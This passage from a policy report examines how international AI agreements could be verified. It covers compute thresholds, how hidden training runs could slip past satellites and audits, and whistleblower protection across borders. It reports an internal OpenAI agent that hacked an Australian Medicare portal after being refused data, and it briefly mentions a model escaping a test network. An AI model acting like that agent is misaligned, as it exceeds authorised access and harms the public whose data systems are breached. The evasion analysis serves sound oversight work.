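| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to inspectors in private | Ready | Loyal or frightened staff may say nothing |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Ready | Staff may lie convincingly |
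| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence without the other state's help | Ready | Other countries may be unable to check it |

Suppose a company declares that it used its chips in March only to answer customers' questions. If power sensor readings suggested that the chips did far more work than those answers required, inspectors would ask what the rest was for.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that governments could not yet verify detailed rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Verification devices outside the chip might take as little as several months to design, build and install. New features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and customers would have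 to replace many of their old ones. Limits on AI weapons would remain difficult to verify even after five years.

The estimate of several months looks optimistic. The RAND paper lists unsolved problems with both kinds of external device, and precise measurement might require millions of them, one for every chip. Installing one per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Both papers also assume that governments want the system to work.

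Secrecy is the other obstacle, because no company wants a rival's government to read its training code. Harack and colleagues suggest that the company first give inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string that is calculated from a file but reveals nothing about its contents. Later the company would load the file into a neutral data centre that both sides had built and inspected. If the file produced the same string, inspectors would know it was the original. Automated tests could then check the file against the rules and report only the result.

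Nobody has such a data centre yet, and a recent voluntary inspection shows why one would be useful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, because it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where the cuts mattered, but outsiders have to trust its judgement. Americans and Chinese would find it much harder to trust an inspector chosen by the other side.

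Anthropic has planned since September to go further. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it will host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff. The evaluators would report incidents as well as check figures. However, a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation, and a treaty would have to bind companies that never offered one.

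### How long would a secret training run take?

A simple formula converts a compute threshold into chips and time:

chip-days = operations ÷ (operations per second × utilisation × 86,400)

A chip-day is one chip working for one day, or 86,400 seconds. Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second, or almost 10^15. The RAND paper says developers commonly reach about 50% utilisation, so 40% is a cautious assumption.

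A run of 10^24 operations, the upper limit in that draft, would then need 10^24 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400), or about 29,000 chip-days. A thousand chips could finish it in a month.

| Size of run | Chip-days | With 1,000 chips | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 29,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 290,000 | 9½ months | 29 days | 3 days |
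| 10^26 operations | 2.9 million | 8 years | 9½ months | 29 days |

A hidden site with 9,000 H100s would be slightly too small for satellites to detect reliably. It could reach 10^24 operations in just over three days, 10^25 in about a month, and 10^26 in less than 11 months. A treaty with a low threshold therefore needs some other way to find small sites.

Small groups of chips could also work together. The draft treaty leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, but a hundred such groups could perform 10^24 operations in 18 days. The draft therefore counts chips as a single cluster if their owner networks them for the same task.

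Small errors matter at the largest companies too. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips run and publish how much computing goes to research on new capabilities. They concede that the basic version is too easy to cheat, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with a million H100s, that error would equal 60,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in seven weeks. Audits this accurate would still help verify a general slowdown, because a company could not secretly devote half its chips to research, but they could not rule out a single forbidden model.

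### Anthropic's models and the 10^26 threshold

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This weakens the case for the highest thresholds, because a rule that applied only to individual models above 10^26 operations would have missed these models.

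Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also concluded that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently. Outsiders cannot check that comparison, since companies rarely publish how much compute they use for training. Still, Anthropic deserves some credit for requesting a rule that is likely to cover more of its own models.

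backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The writer noted that Anthropic's totals include the later stages of training, so the company had not simply left those out. Another user replied that "most" models need not include the largest, which probably used more.

The disclosure most weakens proposals with a threshold near 10^26, such as Belfield's, because a threshold that high misses capable models. It weakens a limit of 10^24 much less, since that limit would probably still cover a frontier Claude model. But enforcing the lower limit means finding sites with a thousand chips, which satellites may miss.

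A single training run is also only part of the computing a developer needs. Anthropic developed the methods behind its present efficiency through years of experiments, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A country that had to discover those methods itself, rather than steal them, would need many more chips, which would make its programme easier to notice.

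Thresholds can also miss capable models. When EU officials drafted the AI Act, the first stage of training accounted for 90–99% of the computing, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now also train models on text written by other models, copy the abilities of large models into smaller ones, and do more training after the first stage. Rules often leave some of this work out of the total, so a small model can gain much of its ability from a large one without reaching the threshold.

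A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. An agency with a few dozen specialists could not examine that many closely, and many of them would be well behind the frontier by then.

Regulators could measure performance instead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would cross each limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect later training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Inspectors would also need access to a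 model to measure its loss, so the measure cannot help them find a hidden model.

### What can staff reveal that instruments cannot?

Instruments can show that a data centre was busy, and better ones may show which program it ran, but they are much less useful for establishing why someone ran it. A company could claim that a large computing job was weather research when it was meant to improve a forbidden model, though the engineer who wrote the code would know its real purpose.

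Staff may also know about results that never reached the inspectors. Suppose a company runs ten tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and submits only the eight that the model failed. Inspectors could confirm that those eight results were genuine, but they might learn about the other two only from someone inside the company.

Ignored warnings are even harder to detect from outside. In the earlier example of the unsealed test network, a network tap might have recorded the model's escape, but not that an engineer had told her manager about the open connection weeks before. That conversation distinguishes a reckless decision from an accident, and a regulator might reasonably treat the two very differently.

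Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. The RAND paper counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These totals leave out many of the people who built the data centres, supplied the chips or paid the bills. Someone in procurement who knows nothing about AI research may still notice an order for 5,000 chips that does not appear in the company's declaration.

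The two main studies disagree about how far to rely on this evidence. The RAND paper treats whistleblower programmes as a full layer of verification, although it calls their effectiveness unclear. Harack and colleagues think that methods based on staff are quick to set up but too unreliable to support an agreement alone. The second view is safer because a lack of reports does not prove that a country is complying, although inspectors can learn from one good report which building to visit.

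### Insiders in arms control

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet nerve agents. Part of his job was to make sure no traces escaped that foreign spies could detect, so he knew better than most how little instruments might detect. In 1992 he and a colleague, Lev Fedorov, revealed in a newspaper that the institute had developed a new and more powerful class of nerve agent, later known as Novichok, while Moscow was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons.

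The Russian authorities arrested Mirzayanov and tried him in secret for revealing state secrets, but dropped the case in 1994 after protests at home and abroad. Russia signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but never declared the new agents. Mirzayanov's warning was accurate, but the treaty's members did not add the agents to its list of controlled chemicals until 2019, the year after attackers used one against the former spy Sergei Skripal in England.

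Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre, suffered far more. He secretly took photographs there before leaving the country, and the *Sunday Times* published his account in October 1986. Experts concluded from his evidence that Israel might have enough material for as many as 200 warheads, many more than most outsiders had thought.

Israeli agents had already lured Vanunu from London to Rome, drugged him and taken him to Israel. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, Israel has repeatedly renewed an order barring him from leaving the country. His disclosure led to no inspections. Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had not broken the treaty, and the IAEA had no right to search Dimona.

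The disclosure of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz had much greater consequences. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. IAEA inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003 and found centrifuges. Further inquiries showed that Iran had hidden nuclear work for years. The agency's board reported the country to the UN Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions.

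It is unclear whether this was whistleblowing. The group credited sources inside Iran but never named them, so the public doesn't know what happened to them. Some accounts suggest that a foreign intelligence service supplied the information. Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare Natanz, because its agreement with the IAEA required notice only six months before nuclear material arrived. The tip mattered because inspectors could follow it up, and they then found violations that were easier to prove.

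The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, when it became clear that Germany was not close to building a bomb, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. He proposed that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should require every country to give its citizens a legal right and duty to report violations to an international body. Governments could not then call such a report treason without breaking the treaty themselves.

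His proposal for citizen reporting would work best in the countries that needed it least. An engineer in a country with independent courts and a free press could rely on the new right to report violations. In a dictatorship, the same police who protected a secret programme would decide what happened to anyone who reported it. Citizen reporting could therefore expose an American violation more easily than a Chinese one, and American negotiators would probably notice this imbalance.

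### Whistleblower clauses in the AI proposals

Neither the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the Chemical Weapons Convention contains a clause protecting whistleblowers, but Koopmanschap and Barten found such protections in five of the eight AI proposals they compared, including MIRI's proposed agreement. The other four with protections are mainly verification studies, which describe what a treaty might include but don't supply a complete text. MIRI's draft treaty also adapts its definition of AI from Chuck Grassley's whistleblower bill in the US Senate.

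The RAND paper comes closest to explaining how such a clause could work:

- The company would regularly send relevant staff to an office that the inspectors controlled. Every visit would last equally long, so managers could not tell who had made a report.
- Staff could privately read their employer's declarations about their own work and say whether anything was false.
- Both sides would agree in advance what staff could reveal. They could describe a violation but not hand over models, data or code.
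- Staff who made accurate reports could receive money or asylum.

These visits would avoid a weakness of encrypted messaging. A government that watches an engineer's screen or controls her phone can read a message before she encrypts it. Even with visits, the company could leave her off the list or send an impersonator. Inspectors would have to compare the list with published research and test whether visitors knew what their supposed jobs required.

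### False reports, spying and closed programmes

Rewards can attract false reports as well as real evidence. An Iraqi engineer known as Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States presented his account to the UN Security Council in February 2003. That month, UN inspectors visited a site he had described and found a wall blocking the route he said trucks used. The invasion still began in March. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had invented the story to bring down Saddam Hussein.

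The RAND paper proposes paying only for allegations that inspectors could confirm independently. This would discourage false reports from people who wanted money, but not from foreign agents or people with political motives. The response to a report should therefore begin with a step that is easy to reverse. The paper suggests asking for an explanation first, then investigating the particular site or team, and pausing its computers only in extreme cases. A pause could cost the company a great deal, and a rival government might plant a false report to cause one.

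Governments also have reason to fear that inspectors will spy. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to gather its own intelligence. Iraq had long made that accusation, and the disclosure damaged the inspectors' credibility even though Iraq had deceived them. An AI company could make the same complaint if interviewers asked how it trained a model when they needed to know only whether it had exceeded a limit. An agreed list of questions would help, because staff could tell their employer if an inspector went beyond it.

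Violations are hardest to detect in a closed programme. The Soviet Union promised in the 1970s to give up biological weapons but secretly employed tens of thousands of people in a weapons programme, much of it inside apparently civilian institutes. Western governments had little firm evidence of its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In more than 15 years, none of the programme's employees had warned the public, because the state controlled their work, their travel and the press.

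An AI project could be much smaller, and may shrink further as AI does more of the research. The RAND paper suggests training AI systems that do engineering to refuse forbidden work and report it. A government could remove that behaviour, but anyone it employed to do so might talk. It would also need electricians, builders and suppliers for the data centre, who would be harder to select for loyalty than a dozen researchers.

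## Is a whistleblower protected when the report crosses a border?

Whistleblowers usually have weaker protection when they report to a foreign government than when they report at home. Whistleblower laws mostly depend on where a person works, and many list the authorities that may receive a report. Those lists rarely include foreign agencies. This gap matters for AI because a model running in one country can break into computers in another.

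### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was working on a task about medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

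OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public. Staff there noticed it about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

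OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that its models were not authorised to access the sites as they did. A government review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's own procedures were not designed for such an incident.

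Nobody is known to have done this, but suppose an engineer on OpenAI's security team had read the internal record on 12 August and told Services Australia the same day. Her warning would have arrived four weeks before the company's, and the agency could have fixed the flaw in its portal that much sooner. She could not have warned the agency during the two months before 12 August because, by OpenAI's account, nobody had noticed the breach yet.

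It is unclear whether anyone broke the law. Computer-crime offences usually require a person who meant to get in without permission, and no human at OpenAI is known to have intended this. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. Australia also had no specific rule requiring AI companies to report such incidents quickly, though the review recommended that the government consider one. Under many whistleblower laws, the engineer would therefore need to show that she reasonably believed there had been a violation.

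### The same report from San Francisco, London or Dublin

If the engineer worked in San Francisco, California law would apply and she could sue in a state court. Her main problem would be that she reported to an Australian agency. SB 53's danger provision does not protect such reports, and the breach was far too small to count as a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency" and does not specify whose government. A court might accept a foreign agency, but no leading case settles the question.

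The general law also covers only violations of local, state or federal law. She could argue that she reasonably believed the intrusion broke the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which applies to some computers abroad. OpenAI would reply that the offence requires intent. Her case might be stronger if OpenAI had violated SB 53 by breaking a promise in its published safety framework.

OpenAI's policy allows reports to any government authority, but a whistleblower probably could not enforce it in court. She would be safer telling an American agency, such as the FBI, and asking it to alert Australia, with which it already cooperates closely. She would then depend on American officials to pass the warning on. If she also emailed Services Australia herself, the company could say that it dismissed her for the email and not for the protected report.

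British law covers a wider range of wrongdoing. The wrongdoing can happen in any country and break any country's law, so a crime under Australian law would count. Reporting it to Services Australia is still a problem, because the agency is not on the British list of prescribed persons. However, a worker can also report to whoever is legally responsible for the matter, and she could argue that the agency is responsible for the security of its own portal.

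If that argument failed, she would have to meet the stricter conditions for press disclosures. A tribunal would consider who received the information, so a confidential email to the agency that owned the portal would be easier to defend than an interview with a newspaper.

Irish law has the same rule on foreign wrongdoing and similar routes for reporting to outside recipients. It also applies the EU's presumption of retaliation. From 2 August she could also have reported to the EU's AI Office with full legal protection, if she reasonably believed that OpenAI had broken the AI Act by not reporting the breach. But that would have helped Australia only if the AI Office had passed her report on.

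| Where she works | Can she report to Services Australia? | Does the breach qualify? | Where she could bring a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Not under SB 53's danger provision; unclear under the general law | Only if she reasonably believed it broke local, state or federal law | A California court |
| London | Perhaps, as the body responsible for the portal; otherwise on stricter conditions | Yes, if she reasonably believed it broke Australian law | An employment tribunal |
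| Dublin | Much as in London | Much as in London | The Workplace Relations Commission, which hears employment disputes |

Australian law might help her too. The Corporations Act can protect employees of foreign corporations, but only if they report to certain recipients, such as the corporate regulator, and Services Australia does not clearly qualify. An Australian court would also have to decide that it had jurisdiction over a dismissal in California. It would struggle to make an American company take her back, though she would have a better chance of collecting compensation.

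### American law and employees abroad

The engineer in London might want to use American law instead, since OpenAI is an American company, but she would probably fail. When American courts interpret an act of Congress, they presume that it applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provided otherwise. This rule is called the presumption against extraterritorial application.

Courts now apply the presumption against extraterritoriality in two steps. They first look for a clear sign that the statute applies abroad. If they find none, they identify the conduct the statute focuses on and ask whether it took place in the United States. If it took place abroad, the claim fails, even if other conduct took place in the United States.

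Three appeals courts have rejected claims by whistleblowers who worked abroad, using the presumption that US statutes don't apply overseas unless Congress says so. In *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006), the whistleblower worked for the Argentine subsidiary of an American medical device maker. The court found that Congress had not considered overseas employees when it wrote the civil protection for whistleblowers in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

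The second case, *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens* (2014), concerned the Dodd-Frank Act's anti-retaliation provision. Liu was a Taiwanese compliance officer at a Chinese subsidiary of a German company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, according to National Law Review's *Second Circuit Affirms No Extraterritorial Application For Dodd-Frank Anti-Retaliation Provision*. He said he had discovered improper payments to officials. The law firm Hinshaw quotes the court's finding of "no indication" that Congress meant the provision to apply abroad. The New York listing did not bring his case within American law.

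Christopher Garvey had stronger links to the United States. As a lawyer for Morgan Stanley in Hong Kong, he told superiors in New York about suspected violations of American securities law and travelled there to help with the internal investigation. He said the company then cut his pay and told him to look for another job. He resigned in 2016.

In *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022), the D.C. Circuit held that Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower provision did not protect an employee who worked only abroad, under a contract governed by Hong Kong law. Garvey argued that the law exists to prevent fraud and that the fraud he reported affected American markets. The court answered that the whistleblower provision regulates employment, so the retaliation against him was foreign regardless of where the fraud had its effects. The Labor Department's review board had treated an employee's permanent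 or main workplace as the key factor. Under that test, an engineer based in San Francisco might keep her American protection during a three-month assignment in London.

Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit Holds that Whistleblower Provision Does Not Apply Extraterritorially* considers the court's reasoning careful but sees a gap in protection at American firms with staff abroad. This gap is a problem for American investors because the people who first notice a fraud may work in the foreign office where it happens. There is also a reasonable case for limiting the law's reach, because if American employment law applied to every American company's operations abroad, two countries' courts could give conflicting rulings on the same dismissal.

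The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably have the same gap, because the Senate bill regulates employment in much the same way and does not clearly state that it applies abroad. It might not protect an engineer in London even if she told the FBI about a model trained in California. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence saying that the Act applies abroad. It did so in another part of Sarbanes-Oxley, which makes it a crime to retaliate against someone for telling law enforcement the truth about a federal offence. The D.C. Circuit notes that this provision expressly applies abroad, but only prosecutors can use it, and it covers only reports to American federal officers.

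Award programmes apply across borders more easily than protections against retaliation do. In September 2014, a month after Liu lost, the SEC awarded more than $30 million to a whistleblower living abroad, its largest award at the time. The agency reasoned that the link to the United States is strong enough if the information leads to a successful American case. Similar reasoning allows foreign sailors to receive American awards for exposing pollution.

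The difference is legally defensible, because an award depends on an American prosecution and a retaliation claim depends on a foreign job. But a whistleblower can receive a large payment years later and still have no American remedy for being dismissed. The SEC programme would help the engineer only if the Medicare breach also involved misleading investors.

### Contracts, secrets and criminal law

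An employment contract may state that the law of Delaware or another distant place governs any dispute. Such a clause often leaves the protections of the employee's workplace in force. California employers generally cannot make someone who lives and works there give up the protection of California law, unless her own lawyer negotiated the term. In Britain, the statutory protection applies whichever law governs the contract. EU rules also preserve the mandatory protections of the country where the employee usually works. Garvey's clause hurt his case because he was trying to avoid the law of the place where he worked.

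Trade secrets are a greater risk. American law gives people immunity if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer, or to a federal, state or local official, to report a suspected violation of the law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to foreign officials. A flaw in Australia's portal is unlikely to be OpenAI's trade secret, but a full log of the agent's actions might reveal how the company trains or tests its models.

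Stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government is also a federal crime, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. Prosecutors would be very unlikely to charge someone who warned an ally about its own hacked website. But a cautious lawyer would still mention the offence, and a frightened client might then say nothing.

American export controls restrict the sharing of certain technology with foreigners, including by email. The rules on hacking tools exempt warnings about a flaw sent to the people responsible for the system, and the engineer's warning fits that exemption. It would not cover a copy of the model or its training code, so she would be much safer describing the flaw without attaching any of the company's files.

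If the agent had belonged to a classified project, she could not safely have told Australia. Giving classified information to a foreign government, even an allied one, is a serious crime in the United States. Neither American nor British secrecy law has a general public-interest defence. She would have had to report to an approved official at home, such as an inspector general. An engineer in China would face an even greater risk under its state-secrets law.

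The case most like the engineer's began in 1973, when Stanley Adams, a manager at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche in Switzerland, told the European Commission that his employer was breaking European competition rules. The Commission later gave the company copies of documents that allowed it to identify him. Swiss police arrested him at the border at the end of 1974, and his wife killed herself while he was in custody. A Swiss court convicted him of economic espionage.

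Adams's information was accurate, and the Commission fined the company. In 1985 the European Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay half of his losses because it had failed to protect his identity. The court held him responsible for the other half, partly because he had not warned officials that the documents could identify him.

An employer's home country can seek the extradition of a whistleblower who has gone abroad. The other country will usually refuse if the conduct isn't a crime under its own law. Hervé Falciani, a computer specialist at HSBC's private bank in Geneva, passed client data to French officials, and a Swiss court sentenced him in his absence to five years in prison. Swiss prosecutors said he had first tried to sell the data, which he denied. Spain twice refused to extradite him because his conduct was not a crime there. Disclosing trade secrets to benefit a foreign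 power has been a crime in Britain since 2023, so the requirement that the conduct be a crime in both countries might protect an engineer in London less well than it protected Falciani in Spain.

If the engineer's employer sponsored her visa and she had to leave the country after losing her job, she could still pursue her claim from abroad, but she would have no salary and would be far from her lawyer and witnesses.

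### Halet v. Luxembourg

The European Court of Human Rights has developed a method for weighing disclosure against secrecy. Its leading case concerns Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. In 2012 he gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly tax returns of multinational companies. They added to an earlier leak about how such companies legally reduced their taxes through Luxembourg. PwC dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000.

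The European court first ruled against Halet, by five votes to two. In February 2023 its Grand Chamber, which hears the most important cases, ruled by 12 votes to 5 that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression. It considered six questions:

- Did he have another effective way to report?
- How strong was the public interest in the information?
- Was the information authentic?
- How much harm did the disclosure cause?
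- Did he act in good faith?
- How severe was the punishment?

Reporting inside PwC would have been pointless, because the tax arrangements were part of its normal business. The Luxembourg courts had decided that the documents revealed little new and that the harm to PwC outweighed their value. The Grand Chamber also considered the harm to PwC's clients and the importance of professional secrecy. It still gave more weight to the public debate on corporate tax, although nobody had shown that the companies had broken the law.

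An engineer in London or Dublin could use the same reasoning. Her information was accurate, it concerned a government's health data, and she gave it in confidence to the agency that needed it. OpenAI would suffer little harm beyond embarrassment if she left out its technical secrets, and dismissing her would be a severe response.

Her case is weakest on the first question. OpenAI was already investigating and did eventually notify Australia, so it could argue that she should have pressed her managers to move faster. She could reply that every day of delay left the agency unaware of a flaw that a criminal might also find. Her case would be much stronger if a manager had told her that the company would not notify Australia, or would not do so for months.

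*Halet* offers whistleblowers slow and uncertain help. The European Court of Human Rights has 46 member states, including Britain and Ireland but not the United States, China or Australia. Applicants must bring their complaint against a government, not an employer, and normally have to go through the national courts first. Halet waited more than ten years from the leak to the final ruling, and then received €15,000 plus costs. The court's six-question test is fair to unusual cases, but whistleblowers can't be sure how it will apply to them before they take the risk.

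### What would protect a cross-border report?

The most direct remedy would be to add foreign regulators to the lists of permitted recipients. An obvious candidate should exist soon, because Australia intends to create an AI safety regulator that can punish companies for failing to report incidents quickly. California could add it by amending SB 53, and British ministers could probably add it to their list by order. American law would also have to extend trade-secret immunity to disclosures made to the same officials, because otherwise a company that lost the dismissal case could still sue the whistleblower over the documents.

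Governments would probably list only their allies' agencies. An engineer in San Francisco would then be protected when warning Australia about a hacked portal, but perhaps not when warning India. Contractors in California would still have no protection under SB 53, whichever agency they told.

Australia's review recommends that the government explore protections for disclosures by AI developers "and others", comparable to existing "Limited Use protections", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The existing rules limit how officials can use information that a company volunteers about a cyberattack. Because these rules protect the company from its regulators, similar ones may do little for employees, who mainly need protection from the company. The words "and others" would still allow legislators to include employees.

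Under mutual recognition, countries would agree that a report protected in one of them was protected in all. If Australian law protected the engineer's email, a California court would have to treat it as protected too. She would need to check only one set of rules. The countries would need fairly similar standards, and the United States would probably need a federal statute or a treaty. Countries would also want safeguards against a government that declared its own spies to be whistleblowers. Mutual recognition would not help if neither country protected the report, as could happen with a warning about a danger that broke no law.

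A treaty could go further and require every member to protect people who make these reports. The closest model is Article 33 of the UN Convention against Corruption, which concerns people who report corruption offences to the competent authorities in good faith and on reasonable grounds. About 190 parties have accepted it, including the United States, China, Britain, Ireland and Australia. But it only requires them to "consider" protective measures, which helps explain why so many governments signed.

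An AI treaty would have to oblige its members to protect whistleblowers, and state explicitly that this covers reports to the competent authorities of any member. It would also need its own definition of what people can report, since Article 33 only covers offences under the corruption convention. Even a well-written clause would not protect workers in countries that didn't join. It would also do little for workers in a country that joined but ignored the treaty, because the officials who broke it might also control the courts.

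An international reporting office would solve the separate problem of whom to tell. OpenAI's email waited for a day and a half in a public inbox, and an engineer's email might have waited just as long. An office with technical staff on duty around the clock could check a report, find the right officials in the affected country and warn them without naming the source. It would need money, secure systems and legal immunity, so that no court or police force could seize its files. The Adams case shows why it would also have to remove identifying details from documents before passing them on. But the office could not reinstate a fired whistleblower, and it could not safely receive classified information unless governments agreed in advance.

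Australia is also considering an arrangement that would rely less on employees. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee wants the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The expert would have a duty to report, and OpenAI could not simply dismiss her. But the company would have to let her in, and she could report only what she could see. OpenAI has said it would support a mandatory reporting framework, which is a smaller concession than admitting an expert.

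Asylum is the last resort for whistleblowers who face prison or violence, not just dismissal. Refugee law protects people outside their own country who have a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as political opinion. An American appeals court accepted in 2000 that exposing government corruption can express a political opinion. Reporting a private company fits that definition less easily, and prosecution under an ordinary secrecy law is not automatically persecution.

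Governments could instead create a special visa for people who reveal serious AI dangers. The United States already has one for criminal informants, capped at 200 a year. With either asylum or a visa, the whistleblower has to leave her country first, preferably with her family. An engineer in China whose employer held her passport might never reach a country that could grant her asylum. Asylum also wouldn't help the engineer in San Francisco if she had lost only her job.

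## Would governments join such a regime and enforce it?

Many governments have endorsed some international cooperation on AI, but by early December 2026 none had accepted a binding international limit on how capable a model may be. The United States opposes strong regulation. China calls for cooperation and human control, mostly in general terms. The EU can already enforce its own law against foreign companies, which gives it some influence even if other governments don't agree.

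### What governments and companies have agreed to

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes the American approach as self-regulation. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to test them, and a board committee to review the results.

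Trump called the accord "morally binding", which gives nobody a right to enforce it. If a company dismissed its auditor, officials could not fine it under the accord, and an employee who reported the dismissal might be unable to show that the company had broken a law. California could enforce the promise under SB 53 if a large developer copied it into its published safety framework. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

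Trump has since become more opposed to regulation. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would oppose "any form of robust regulation" of AI, though he accepted that it had "some bad elements" to manage. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) notes that no new rule or executive action accompanied the speech.

China has created an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it there on 16 July, and the founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the Global South (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). *World AI Cooperation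 Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty, so it can bind its members. But its stated aims, such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", do not oblige anyone to limit a training run or admit an inspector.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use in a 30 November statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He plans to pursue it when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding.

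The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. A scientific panel of 40 experts summarises the evidence without recommending particular policies, and governments discuss AI at a yearly Global Dialogue. Neither body deals with military AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, but lost by 117 votes to 2.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further and asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). That is fast, but governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in about nine months. However, they already had a framework convention and a short list of chemicals to control.

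Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the agreement has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

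| Initiative | Who has accepted it | Main content | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU member states; it also covers foreign companies that offer models there | Risk assessment, security and incident reporting for the most capable models | Yes |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatory countries | Cooperation on AI development and governance | A treaty, but its aims set no limits on AI |
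| White House accord | Trump and six companies | Internal controls, outside auditors and board review | No |
| US–China dialogue | Both governments | Talks and a channel for incident alerts | No |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Some outside testing and shared alerts | No |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly | Scientific reports and discussion | No |
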